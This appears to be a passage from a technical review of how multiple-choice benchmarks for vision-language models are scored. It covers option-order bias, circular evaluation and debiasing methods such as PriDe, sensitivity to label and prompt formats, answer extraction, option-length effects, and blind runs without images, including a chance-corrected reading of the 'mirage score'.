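Almost all of OpenFlamingo's single-pass score came from guessing or from favouring one answer letter. The gap between the two LLaVA models grew from 2.1 to 4.7 points. Liu and colleagues consider this an advantage because the larger gap separates the models more clearly.

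Some of the drop is unrelated to option order. A model that answers correctly 90% of the time, whatever the order, has only a 65.6% chance of passing four times in a row. Refusals also add up across passes. GPT-4v refused to answer in 1.8% of passes, often when the question was about a celebrity, and Liu and colleagues estimate that its score on the MMBench test set would have been up to 1.9 points higher without refusals. The size of the drop is therefore a poor measure of order sensitivity unless the evaluator also knows how often the model fails when the same order is repeated.

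Circular evaluation can also miss order effects, because four rotations cover only 4 of the 24 possible orders. In the table above, a model that fails only when the newspaper comes immediately before the umbrella would pass all four rotations, because none of them has that sequence, although it would fail in 6 of the 24 orders. Starting each item from its own random order varies which pairs of options are missed in this way.

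### Averaging and voting over orders

Instead of requiring every answer to be right, an evaluator can combine the answers into one. If the model's probabilities are available, the score for an option is the average probability of whichever letter stood beside it:

*P*(option) = [*P*₁(its letter in order 1) + … + *P*ₖ(its letter in order *K*)] / *K*.

The option with the highest average becomes the answer. Without access to probabilities, the evaluator can take the content that the model chose most often. The results can differ sharply from those of circular evaluation, as the expected scores of four hypothetical models on four-option items show:

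| Hypothetical model | One pass | Circular evaluation | Vote over four rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows 60%, guesses afresh on the rest | 70% | 60.2% | 70% |
| Always answers A | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Right 90% of the time on each item, otherwise picks one particular distractor | 90% | 65.6% | 97.2% |
| Guesses from the text, correctly on half the items | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Voting finds the answer the model favours after its preferences for positions and letters cancel out, assuming ties are broken at random. Circular evaluation counts only the items that the model answers correctly in every option order tested. Voting suits an estimate of what a system could achieve with several runs, while circular evaluation suits a claim that individual answers are dependable.

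When Zheng and colleagues averaged probabilities over all rotations of the options, accuracy on ARC, a collection of school science questions, rose by an average of 5.7 points across the 20 text models. The spread in accuracy between option letters fell by 8.6 points. The averaging required four times the computation.

Two orders can achieve part of this. Ok and colleagues multiplied each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order. Reversing four options swaps A with D and B with C, so a steady preference for earlier letters cancels out. A preference for A and D over B and C remains, because each option stays within the same pair of letters.

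### Estimating the bias and subtracting it

A cheaper approach estimates the model's preference for each letter on a small sample and then corrects its answers on all other items, which need only one pass. Zheng and colleagues call their version PriDe. They assume that the probability a model gives a letter is proportional to the product of two things, its prior preference for that letter and its belief in the option beside it:

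observed(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(option).

Over a full set of rotations, every letter stands beside every option once. Averaging the logarithms of the observed probabilities therefore adds the same amount of belief to each letter, and the differences that remain come from the prior:

prior(letter) ∝ exp(average over rotations of log observed(letter)).

PriDe computes this prior on, say, 5% of the items, averages it, and divides it out of the rest:

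corrected(option) ∝ observed(letter) / prior(letter).

Suppose the prior is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each of the other letters. On the umbrella item, the model gives 0.44 to A (suitcase), 0.36 to B (umbrella), 0.12 to C and 0.08 to D. Dividing each probability by its prior gives 1.1, 1.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so the answer changes from the suitcase to the umbrella. PriDe doesn't need an answer key. It also doesn't have to separate position from letter, because the prior covers any bias toward A in its usual place, whether the bias comes from the letter or the position.

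With a 5% sample, PriDe takes 1.15 times as much compute as a single pass on four-option items. On ARC, it lowered the spread between letters by 5.6 points and raised accuracy by 1.3 points. This was a good part of the bias reduction from full rotation, but much less of the accuracy gain. PriDe doesn't help every model. On MMLU, the spread for Llama-2-70B rose from 4.1 to 5.7 points. Models trained on the same data were also biased towards different letters, so each model needs its own estimate.

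Ok and colleagues compared PriDe with the product of an order and its reverse, again on text models:

| Method | Accuracy range when the key moves between letters | Pairs of models whose ranking changes with order | Change in accuracy | Change in share of items with the same wrong answer in every order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.7 points | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
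| Order and its reverse | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| PriDe, then order and its reverse | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

PriDe barely changed the flip rate and mainly altered which letters the unstable answers fell on. Combining two option orders instead made more answers stable, including many wrong ones. An evaluator who reports only the spread between letters would miss this difference.

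Atabuzzaman and colleagues designed a correction for vision-language models. They estimate one set of letter preferences, *B*₁, by giving the model prompts with no meaningful content, and another, *B*₂, by averaging its answer probabilities over 10% of the real items. After centring both on zero, they average them and subtract the result from the logits *L*, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities:

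*B* = (*B*₁ + *B*₂)/2

*L*′ = *L* − *a* × *B*, where *a* = α/(1 + exp(*c* − τ)).

Here *c* is the highest of the four logits minus their mean, a rough measure of the model's confidence. By default α is 1 and τ is 2, so the correction shrinks as confidence grows. With these values, the correction changes the gap between two letters by at most 0.88 logits, so it can overturn a choice only if the model assigned it less than about 2.4 times the probability of the alternative.

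In the tests on five of the photo collections, the correction helped the weaker model much more:

| Model | Medium items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | +1.7 to +21.3 points | 0 to +6.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.6 to +1.0 points | −0.7 to +1.8 points |

The bias was strongest on hard items, yet LLaVA gained more on medium ones. When a model can't tell two similar birds apart, it has little other information to choose by once its preference for A is removed. The method also depends on each letter being correct equally often, as is the case for these items. If A were correct more often than D, the average over real items would count some correct answers as bias.

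Both corrections need the model's probabilities and suit only models that answer with a letter straight away. *Look at the Text* (2024) points out that PriDe corrects the probabilities of the first token, and that a model's written answer may behave differently. For a commercial model that reasons at length before answering, rotation or voting is usually the practical choice.

### Order-proof answers without the image

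All of these methods move options between positions and letters, so they cannot remove a preference for an option's content. The text guesser from the umbrella example therefore passes circular evaluation without the photo, and a high score is no evidence that a model used the image.

*SDGBiasBench* (2026), a benchmark about the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, tested the model InstructBLIP-7B on questions without images and sorted its answers into optimistic, pessimistic and conservative ones. Changing the order or labels of the options altered the proportions, but optimistic answers remained the most common and conservative ones the least common.

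The preference may depend on an option's length rather than its plausibility. A model that favours long options will choose the longest one in every rotation, so circular evaluation will mark it correct whenever the correct answer is the longest. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test that rewrites the hard bird and dog items so that the correct description is either longer or shorter than the distractors.

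GPT-4 scored only 2.9% on MMBench from the text alone, after Liu and colleagues had filtered the questions. They had asked several language models, including GPT-4, to answer without images, and used the results to find and remove unsuitable items. This filter must account for much of the low score, because rotation alone would not have stopped GPT-4 from choosing the same plausible answer every time.

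### Which corrections carry over from text to images

In November 2026, Zhang tested whether training-free corrections that had worked on text also work on images, using seven models of up to 8 billion parameters. The study covers what Zhang calls Jev-style decision models, which give an ordinary vision-language model the image, the question and the lettered options, have it process the prompt once, and return the most probable letter. The results may not apply to models that reason before they answer.

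Averaging over rotations carried over best. Zhang averaged log probabilities, which exactly cancels any position effect that adds a fixed amount to each letter's logit. With averaging, reversing the list of options changed fewer answers in all 40 combinations of model and dataset that Zhang ran in full. Accuracy rose by about 1.4 points on average, with gains ranging from 0.1 points for LLaVA-OneVision to 3.4 for Idefics3. In a smaller test, averaging over five random orders gave accuracies within 0.8 points of those from rotations, so the choice of orders seems to matter little for average accuracy.

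On the satellite images, which have a fixed list of land types, averaging lowered the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-VL-4B, from 57.3% to 54.5%, though the loss is uncertain because there are few land types. Its accuracy on annual crops, first in the list, fell from 55% to 36%, while accuracy on pasture, sixth in the list, rose from 30% to 51%. The original order had favoured some land types by accident. When Zhang assigned the land types to random positions in a sample of 300 items, averaging raised the same model's accuracy by 2 points.

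Dividing out a prior was less reliable. Zhang estimated the prior by averaging the model's answers over at least eight images with the same question and options. This raised accuracy by 0.3 to 4.5 points on the satellite images and on photos of cat and dog breeds, but most visual questions occur only once, so their answers can't be averaged this way. Pooling different A-OKVQA questions didn't solve the problem. The options that the model favoured were mostly the ones that were often correct (a correlation of 0.83 to 0.86), and dividing out the preference lowered the number of correct answers in all four models tested. This isn't direct evidence against PriDe, which rotates each item's options to separate letter from content.

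Zhang also showed the options one at a time and asked whether each was correct. This makes order irrelevant, but the Qwen models scored 5.8 points lower on MMMU than they did with averaging over rotations, and the drop was usually smaller elsewhere. Zhang suggests that the models benefit from comparing the options.

The last correction replaces each image with a plain grey one, measures which options the model still favours, and subtracts that preference. It raised one model's accuracy on satellite images by 10.5 points but lowered another's by 3.5. On A-OKVQA it lowered every Qwen model's accuracy, by 4.2 to 8.6 points. These models still answered 41% to 45% of the questions correctly when given grey images, well above the about 25% expected from chance, so the correction was removing useful knowledge along with the bias.

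## Fixing the labels, punctuation and wording of the prompt

Even when every model sees the same option orders, the evaluator still has to decide how to print the options. The umbrella item could end in either of these ways:

> A. A suitcase
> B. An umbrella
> C. A newspaper
> D. A guitar

> (a) A suitcase, (b) An umbrella, (c) A newspaper, (d) A guitar

The two lists differ in labels, punctuation and separators. The evaluator also chooses the wording of the instruction and the rule that extracts a letter from the reply. Whoever wrote the benchmark usually decides how long each option is. All of these details can change a model's score, though they shouldn't matter to someone who can see the photo.

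### Forty-eight formats for the same options

In a paper first posted in November 2025 and later revised, Rosenthal and colleagues combined four sets of labels (A, a, 1 and I), four kinds of punctuation ("A:", "A.", "A)" and "(A)") and three separators (line break, comma and semicolon) to make 48 formats. They tested seven open models, whose language models have about 4 to 7 billion parameters, on questions from A-OKVQA, MMBench, V\*Bench and two benchmarks of high-resolution images, HRBench-4K and MME-RealWorld-Lite. The models saw every rotation of the options, as in circular evaluation, but each correct reply counted separately, even if the model got other rotations of the same question wrong. The models answered without sampling.

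These are the A-OKVQA results for the two formats that the paper contrasts:

| Model | "(a)" with line breaks | "A." with commas |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.0% | 87.3% |
| Phi-4 | 82.6% | 82.8% |
| Phi-3.5 | 78.7% | 76.9% |
| Gemma-3 | 78.1% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 44.3% | 83.6% |
| LLaVA-OV | 42.4% | 89.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 12.3% | 73.8% |

LLaVA-OV moves from second-last place to first, a difference of more than 47 points. Across all 48 formats, its scores range from 3.8% to 91.1%. The top-ranked model also changes with the format on MME-RealWorld-Lite. On the other three benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL always comes first, though models below it change places.

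On V\*Bench, the researchers added larger models and two commercial ones:

| Model | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.65% | 77.44% | 81.71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 78.85% | 80.52% | 81.54% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 32.31% | 34.41% | 36.25% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 41.78% | 45.09% | 47.65% |
| GPT-5.2-nano | 57.21% | 59.70% | 61.41% |
| GPT-5.2-mini | 67.61% | 70.05% | 71.81% |

The larger Qwen model was steadier than the smaller one, but the larger Gemma model was less steady than its smaller version. In 7 of the 48 formats, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the 32-billion-parameter one.

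### Replies that the scoring program could not match

The models in this study were told to reply with the letter alone, without a bracket, colon or dot. The scoring program accepted only an exact match, so "A" was correct but "A." and "A)" were wrong. Most of the drop in accuracy came from replies that were not valid labels. In the "(a)" format, only 47.5% of LLaVA-OV's replies were valid, and 42.4% of all its replies were correct. About 89% of the valid replies were therefore correct, almost the same as its accuracy with "A." and commas. Qwen2-VL shows the same pattern, with 54% of its replies valid and 82% of those correct.

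This calculation isn't conclusive, since the items with valid replies may have been easier, but another result in the same paper supports it. The researchers also applied PriDe, which corrects the probabilities of the valid labels and so doesn't need a written reply. In the same "(a)" format, LLaVA-OV then scored 91.4%, Qwen2-VL 87.2% and LLaVA-1.5 77.1%. The models could evidently choose well among the options even when the program could not match what they wrote.

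Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that failures to follow the instruction play only a minor role, because close to 100% of replies are valid for most models and formats. This holds on average, but not in their most striking example.

Some changes to the prompt's format have large effects even when nearly every reply is valid. LLaVA-OV scored 91.1% on A-OKVQA with capital letters but 59.9% with Roman numerals, dots and line breaks, although 99.4% of its replies in the second format were valid. Model rankings can also change when every reply is readable. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, with dots and line breaks in both cases, Phi-4 beat Qwen2.5-VL by 2.5 points when the labels were lowercase letters but lost by 1.2 points when they were numbers.

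### How a label can disappear into a token

A tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. It may split "A." into "A" and ".", but "(A)" into "(A" and ")". In the second case, the bare token "A" never appears in the list of options, even though the model is supposed to answer with it. The model receives each token as a separate list of numbers, called an embedding, and nothing in the tokenizer links "(A" to "A", so the model has to learn the connection in training.

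This may also explain the invalid replies. The researchers limited each reply to the number of tokens the longest label needs, which is one for letters. A model that copies "(a" from the list uses up its only token and gets no credit, even if the option is right.

To see how much this mattered, Rosenthal and colleagues compared formats that keep every label as a separate token with formats that do not. They also measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the fused and bare labels, where 1 means that they point in the same direction and 0 that they are unrelated:

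| Model | Similarity of fused and bare labels | Average change in accuracy when labels fuse |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.03 | −43.4 points |
| LLaVA-OV | 0.27 | −30.6 points |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.26 | −18.3 points |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.01 | −5.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.24 | +0.9 points |
| Phi-4 | 0.61 | +4.2 points |

Gemma-3's tokenizer never fuses the labels, and its accuracy varied least. But fusion alone doesn't cause the failure. LLaVA-OV, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL use the same type of tokenizer, and only Qwen2.5-VL was unaffected, so it must have learned to handle fused labels in training. Similarity also predicts the accuracy loss poorly, since Phi-3.5 has the lowest similarity but a fairly small loss.

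Fusion also can't explain why some labels work better than others when all of them are separate tokens. To explain this, the researchers examined attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier tokens it uses when producing the next one. They found four heads in Qwen2.5-VL that concentrate on the option labels, and measured the gap in attention between the most attended label and the second. Label sets with larger gaps had higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.93 on both A-OKVQA and V\*Bench. On V\*Bench, lowercase letters had a gap of 0.65 and an accuracy of 80.1%, while Roman numerals had a gap of 0.50 and an accuracy of 74.3%. The evidence is thin because each correlation is based on only four or five label sets in one model. Anything that raises the model's confidence in its answer might also widen the gap.

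Familiarity doesn't fully explain the effect of labels. With "alpha", "beta", "gamma" and "delta" as labels, Qwen2.5-VL averaged 76.7% on V\*Bench, slightly more than with numbers, and Phi-4 averaged 70.9%, slightly less than with numbers. With "key", "desk", "tree" and "sea", which have meanings of their own, the averages fell to 60.8% for Qwen2.5-VL and 45.0% for Phi-4.

Rosenthal and colleagues also described the possible formats to each model and asked which would suit it best. Six of the seven models named a format that ranked well above the middle of the 48 for that model, with average ranks between 5.4 and 14.4. The seventh, Phi-4, named one with an average rank of 34. The researchers interpret this as an implicit awareness of which formats work. But five of the six named the same format, capital letters with colons and line breaks. A simpler explanation is that they may have named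 it because it is common in written tests, which would require no knowledge of their own processing.

Finally, the researchers asked the questions without options. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.67 between the model rankings with and without options on V\*Bench, 0.52 on HRBench-4K and only 0.09 on A-OKVQA. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest average multiple-choice score on A-OKVQA but the lowest score without options. The researchers see this as a sign that multiple choice partly measures skill at selecting options. But many A-OKVQA questions have several reasonable answers, and another language model judged the free-text replies against a single reference answer, so the low agreement may partly reflect the marking.

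### How much ordinary formats matter

The range between a model's scores on its best and worst formats is a worst-case measure that grows with the number of formats. If 48 scores varied independently around the same average with a standard deviation of one point, the highest and lowest would typically differ by about 4.5 points. GPT-5.2-mini's range on V\*Bench is 4.2 points, or about eight items on this small benchmark, so it is weak evidence that any particular format helps or harms this model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 9-point range is harder to attribute to chance, because its accuracy was consistently about 5 points higher with letters than with numbers or Roman numerals.

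The researchers also estimated average effects across all models and benchmarks, using a regression that gives each pairing of model and benchmark its own starting level. Compared with a format that uses lowercase letters, a single bracket and commas, they found these changes:

| Change in format | Average effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Capital letters | +6 points |
| Numbers | +5 points |
| Double brackets, as in "(a)" | −6 points |
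| Line breaks | +1 point |

These averages combine models that are barely affected with models that fail. The effect of double brackets also depends on the label, which the regression doesn't account for. On A-OKVQA, LLaVA-OV scored about 91% with both "A)" and "(A)", but switching from "a)" to "(a)" lowered its score by 48 to 87 points, depending on the separator.

Some of the troublesome formats are common. The paper lists "(a)" with line breaks as the standard format of A-OKVQA, and MMMU and MMMU-Pro label their options "(A)". Comma-separated lists with Roman numerals are surely much rarer.

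The full results also allow a narrower comparison of three formats, which put each option on its own line after a capital letter and a colon, dot or single bracket. On A-OKVQA, each model's accuracy varied by at most 0.6 points across these formats, and all seven models kept the same rank. On MMBench, HRBench-4K and MME-RealWorld-Lite, the largest difference was under 2 points. Nearly tied models still changed places. On MMBench, LLaVA-OV led Qwen2-VL by 0.08 points with dots and trailed it by 0.02 with colons. Counting such swaps as rank reversals makes a benchmark seem less reliable than it is, because gaps this small don't justify ranking one model above the other.

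### The wording of the instruction

In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) mainly varied the instruction. They wrote 61 prompts in 15 categories and tested ten models on MMStar, MMMU-Pro and the video question-answering benchmark MVBench. Their baseline prompt was "Answer with the option letter from the given choices directly." Other prompts included an instruction to reason step by step, a required output format, the promise of a reward or spelling mistakes.

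Accuracy changed by up to 15% for some prompts and models, while three repeated runs of the open models on MMStar had a standard deviation of less than 0.3 points. The full spread across prompts overstates the effect of an evaluator's ordinary choice of wording, because some of the prompts are not neutral rewordings. An instruction to act as a careless student roughly halved the accuracy of the commercial models, and another prompt includes the statement that option A has a 25% chance of being correct.

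To reduce the influence of extreme prompts, Ismithdeen and colleagues calculated a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest 10% of scores before averaging. On the four-option version of MMMU-Pro, this changed the comparison between leading models:

| Model | Plain instruction | Trimmed mean over prompts |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-38B | 59.3% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.3% | 57.0% |
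| GPT-4o | 53.5% | 57.8% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 49.5% | 47.8% |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 36.6% | 33.1% |

With the plain instruction, GPT-4o is almost 6 points behind the best model, but on the trimmed mean the two are practically level. This is probably because the plain instruction requires a letter straight away. The commercial models did better when the prompt allowed reasoning, while the open models did best with short, direct instructions. Whether to let a model reason before answering is a decision about what to test, so the evaluator should make it openly instead of leaving it to a phrase such as "directly". These models date from 2024, and the effect may be larger or smaller in newer models that reason by default.

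*DARE* (Sterz, Pfeiffer and Vulić, 2024) used fewer wordings, all of them reasonable. The benchmark covers counting, spatial order, common sense, culture and mistakes in image descriptions. Its main test has 1,197 questions, each with four options and one correct answer. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash, LLaVA 1.6 and Idefics2 answered them under three instructions: one adapted from the text benchmark MMLU, a request to imagine being a student for whom the answers are crucial, and a plain description of the task. When the models replied with a letter, the standard deviation across the three wordings was between 1 and 11 points, depending on the model and category. Gemini had the highest average in most categories but was also among the most sensitive to wording. On spatial order it averaged 71.6% with a standard deviation of 11 points.

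In the 2025 journal version, Sterz and colleagues define robustness as consistent performance across such variations. Three wordings are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely, but they show that the wording of the instruction could account for a gap of a few points on one of these categories.

### Getting the letter out of the reply

The required output format can affect scores more than the rest of the instruction. Sterz and colleagues also asked for replies in JSON, a structured format that software can read, such as `{"answer": "B"}`. Idefics2 scored between 47% and 79% in the five categories when it replied with a letter, but 0% in all of them when asked for JSON. GPT-4 and Gemini handled JSON well, and both scored higher with it than with plain letters on the culture questions. A test that requires JSON can therefore be useful to someone who needs JSON, but its score is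 a poor measure of what a model can recognize in an image.

Two manual checks suggest that rules based on text patterns can extract answers well from free-text replies. Ismithdeen and colleagues compared the extracted letter with the one a human would infer from the reply, and the two agreed in 99.7% of cases for InternVL2.5-38B and 99.3% for GPT-4o. Sterz and colleagues inspected 50 of Gemini's answers that their program had marked wrong and found that three were right. If that share held for all wrong answers, a model with a measured score of 70% would have a true score of about 71.8%. This error is tolerable in a rough score, but not in a comparison of two models a point apart when the rule fails more often for one of them.

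It therefore helps to settle on the extraction rule before looking at scores, and to report the share of replies it cannot read for each model and format. If the A-OKVQA comparison above had shown "42.4% correct, 52.5% unreadable" for LLaVA-OV, few readers would have mistaken the drop for a loss of visual ability. Reading a small sample of replies by hand also catches failures that the share alone doesn't explain.

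### The wording and length of the options

The text of the options can also affect the score. DARE includes three versions of many questions, each with a different set of options. In the counting category, the correct number stays the same, but the option may be "3" in one version and "there are 3" in another. LLaVA 1.6 answered 49.2% of the counting questions correctly in the standard version, but only 16.8% correctly in all three. If its results on the three versions were independent, the second figure would be about 12%, so the model's answers depended heavily on the version. The distractors changed too, so the wording of the correct option is not the only possible cause.

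Length has a more clearly established effect, at least in one class of models. Diffusion vision-language models start with a fully masked reply and fill it in over several steps, instead of writing one token after another. In the length test from *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, GPT-4o rewrote the options of the hard bird and dog items in four ways: all long, all short, only the correct option short, and only the correct option long. These are the results of four of the six models on the bird items, with the species names left out:

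| Model | All long | All short | Correct option shorter | Correct option longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaViDa-Dream | 38.6% | 48.9% | 2.8% | 96.5% |
| LaViDa-LLaDA | 51.9% | 48.1% | 6.4% | 97.7% |
| MMaDA-MixCoT | 39.0% | 42.1% | 12.8% | 89.7% |
| LLaDA-V | 63.6% | 51.3% | 47.0% | 82.3% |

A model that always avoided the short option would score 0% in the third column, and one that always picked the longest would score 100% in the fourth. The two LaViDa models come close to both scores. Guessing would give 25%, so a score of 2.8% means that option length is overriding what the model can see. The same model has some ability to tell the birds apart, since it scores 38.6% and 48.9% when the options are equal in length.

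Reversing the order of the options made little difference in most cases. On easy dog items, where the distractors came from unrelated categories, most of the models were almost always right regardless of option length. Length affected their answers mainly when their predictions from the image were uncertain. In LaViDa-LLaDA, the preference for longer options was present from the start. When the correct option was shorter, the model's prediction after the first step matched its final answer in 97.3% of cases, so later steps rarely corrected a mistake.

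Ordinary models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. They typically scored between 19% and 51% when the correct bird description was shorter and the options included species names. A simple check for any benchmark is to score a program that always picks the longest option. If that score is well above chance, part of every model's score may come from option length.

### One format, several, or each model's best

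Using one fixed format for every model requires the fewest runs, and others can repeat the test exactly if the full prompt and extraction rule are public. But the chosen format might break one model. Capital letters with a dot and line breaks are a sensible default because results differed little between the ordinary formats. Rosenthal and colleagues also recommend checking that each model's tokenizer keeps the labels as separate tokens.

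Averaging over several formats reduces the influence of any single choice, but the result depends on which formats are included. Averaged over all 48 formats, LLaVA-OV scores 81.3% on A-OKVQA, well below the roughly 90% it scores in most formats with letters or numbers, because the average includes formats in which the program could hardly read its replies. An average over three or four formats that people use is more meaningful, and a trimmed mean is useful when there are many more. If only one pass is feasible, the evaluator can randomly assign one of the three or four formats to each item and keep the same assignment for all models.

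Scoring each model in its best format comes closest to what a developer could achieve by tuning the prompt. But the highest of many scores is partly luck. If chance alone gave the scores of 48 formats a standard deviation of one point, the best would be about 2.2 points above the true average, and trying more prompts would increase that gap. The format therefore has to be chosen on separate questions from those used to score the model. Rosenthal and colleagues picked each model's best format on HRBench-4K and used it on other benchmarks. The chosen formats worked for the models that had failed in A-OKVQA's standard format, but the average change from the standard format was only +0.7 points on MMBench, zero on MME-RealWorld-Lite and −1.0 on V\*Bench.

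For a public ranking, it is usually best to use one ordinary prompt format and check the ranking with two more runs, each in a different ordinary format. If two models change places between runs, the results don't establish which is better.

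## Running the benchmark without the images

Once the prompt text is fixed, the evaluator can rerun the whole benchmark without the images. The blind accuracy from this run measures how often a model answers correctly from its text prior alone, meaning whatever it can infer about the answer from the question, the options and its general knowledge. The text guesser from the umbrella example relies only on this prior.

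By 2017, researchers had shown that models trained on the first VQA dataset could answer correctly from the question alone, as Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) recount in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* This finding led to a second, more balanced version of the dataset. On Visual7W, an early multiple-choice dataset, researchers also tested models on the question and options without the image. This test is a more relevant precedent for multiple-choice benchmarks because the options can contain clues that the question does not.

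### Choices in a blind run

The evaluator can leave the image out or replace it with a plain grey or black one. Leaving it out removes the visual tokens, so the input no longer has its usual form. A plain image keeps that form, but the model may recognise that the picture is blank and decline to answer, though it often answers anyway. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B black images, and in 74% of cases it answered as if the image supported the question. Either method is defensible if the evaluator uses the same one for every model.

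When the images are removed, everything else in the prompt should stay the same, including the option order, the labels and the limit on reasoning. This can be difficult. In *Mirage*, the best-known study of blind accuracy, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) set the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5 to high with images but to medium without them, because at the high setting some blind replies never ended. They found no significant difference between the two settings on the datasets where they compared them. Their prompts also named the benchmark, and adding the name raised the blind accuracy of Google's Gemini-3-Pro on two medical benchmarks. They suggest that the model had learned patterns in these datasets from public data. An evaluator who wants to know how many items can be answered from their text alone should leave the name out.

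Researchers can tell the model that the image is missing or leave this out of the prompt. A model that isn't told may describe the missing image without expressing any doubt, which Asadi and colleagues call a mirage. To measure how often this happens, they wrote 200 questions about nonexistent images, such as a request to read a licence plate, and had GPT-5 judge whether each reply showed any uncertainty. Every model they tested, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude, showed no uncertainty more than 60% of the time on average. When they added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. An ordinary benchmark prompt therefore discourages models from pointing out that the image is missing.

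Some models will decline to answer anyway, and the result can depend on how the evaluator counts refusals. Suppose a model receives 1,000 four-option items without images. It answers 400, 240 correctly, and declines the other 600.

| Treatment of refusals | Blind accuracy |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 24% |
| Replace each with a random option | 39% |
| Leave them out | 60% |

The first figure looks like chance, which suggests that the text contains no clues to the answers. The last figure looks alarming, but the model may have answered only the items that were easy to guess. Requiring the model to choose an option comes closest to measuring how well it can answer from the text alone. If it still declines some items, the share of refusals should be reported with the score.

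Empty replies should be counted separately from wrong answers. Ahmed and colleagues gave five commercial and open models 4,751 questions from ten datasets, with and without images, and capped most replies at 128 tokens. GPT-5.5's replies were empty 78.9% of the time without the image and 38.4% of the time with it. Counting these as wrong would have produced a large accuracy gap between the two runs, much of it unrelated to what the model could see.

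### Choosing a baseline

The minimum comparison for accuracy without the images is chance accuracy under the same scoring rule. Always choosing the most frequent answer, or the longest option, gives a second baseline that can be higher than chance. A third baseline gives the model only the options. If the model scores as well with the options alone as it does with the question added, the clues to the answer are in how the options were written.

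The Polish benchmark introduced in *Jako Tako or Fluent?* shows why the baseline matters. Its makers ran six model configurations without images, kept the prompts unchanged, and scored multiple-choice items with circular evaluation:

| Question type | Random choice | Blind accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 50% | 48% to 54% |
| Multiple choice, circular | 0.4% | 4% to 29% |

The yes/no scores are higher but show almost no use of text clues, whereas a multiple-choice score of 29% is far above chance. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest score, 4%. It may have found fewer clues than the other models or declined to answer more often, but the score alone doesn't show which.

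The same study also removed the question and kept the image and the options. Multiple-choice accuracy was between 40% and 56%, only 5 to 17 points below the normal run. A model can apparently answer many of these items correctly without the question, by choosing the option that best fits the image. A blind run would not detect this weakness, because the model needs the image to exploit it.

### The 70 to 80% figure

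Asadi and colleagues ran four leading models of the time, GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on six benchmarks. Three were general (MMMU-Pro, Video-MME and Video-MMMU, which asks about educational videos). The other three covered radiology (VQA-RAD), microscopy (MicroVQA) and expert-level medicine (MedXpertQA-MM). In the blind run, the models received the same prompts without the images or video frames and were not told that anything was missing.

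They summarise the results with what they call the mirage score:

mirage score = blind accuracy / accuracy with images.

The average over the six benchmarks was between 70% and 80% for each model. The average over the models ranged from 60% to 99% depending on the benchmark, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end. The Decoder's press report on the study, *AI models confidently describe images they never saw*, interpreted the 70% to 80% averages as meaning that the image contributed only the remaining 20 to 30 percent of overall performance.

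That reading credits the text with points that a model would get by guessing. VQA-RAD, as used in the study, consists of 430 yes/no questions. A model that scores 70% with the images and flips a coin without them would have a mirage score of 71%, although the text told it nothing. Subtracting chance accuracy *c* from both figures removes this effect:

corrected ratio = (blind accuracy − *c*) / (accuracy with images − *c*).

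If a model guesses at random on every item it cannot solve, the corrected ratio is the number of items it can solve without the images divided by the number it can solve with them.

To apply this to MMMU-Pro, one first has to establish how many options each item had. The benchmark is best known for its version with up to ten options, where chance accuracy is 12.8%. Asadi and colleagues describe theirs as 1,730 questions with four options, labelled A to D, so chance is about 25%. GPT-5.1 answered 829 of them correctly without images, or 47.9%, and 76.0% with images. Its raw ratio is 0.63, but the corrected one is

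(47.9 − 25) / (76.0 − 25) = 22.9 / 51.0 = 0.45.

On ten-option questions, the same two accuracies would give 0.56, so using the wrong number of options would noticeably change the result. The paper gives enough figures to repeat the calculation for three models on two benchmarks. MedXpertQA-MM questions have five options, so chance accuracy is 20%.

| Benchmark | Model | Blind | With images | Raw ratio | Corrected ratio |
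|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |

After the correction, the text accounts for about one third to two thirds of these models' above-chance performance. That share is below 70 to 80%, but it is still a serious problem for benchmarks meant to test vision.

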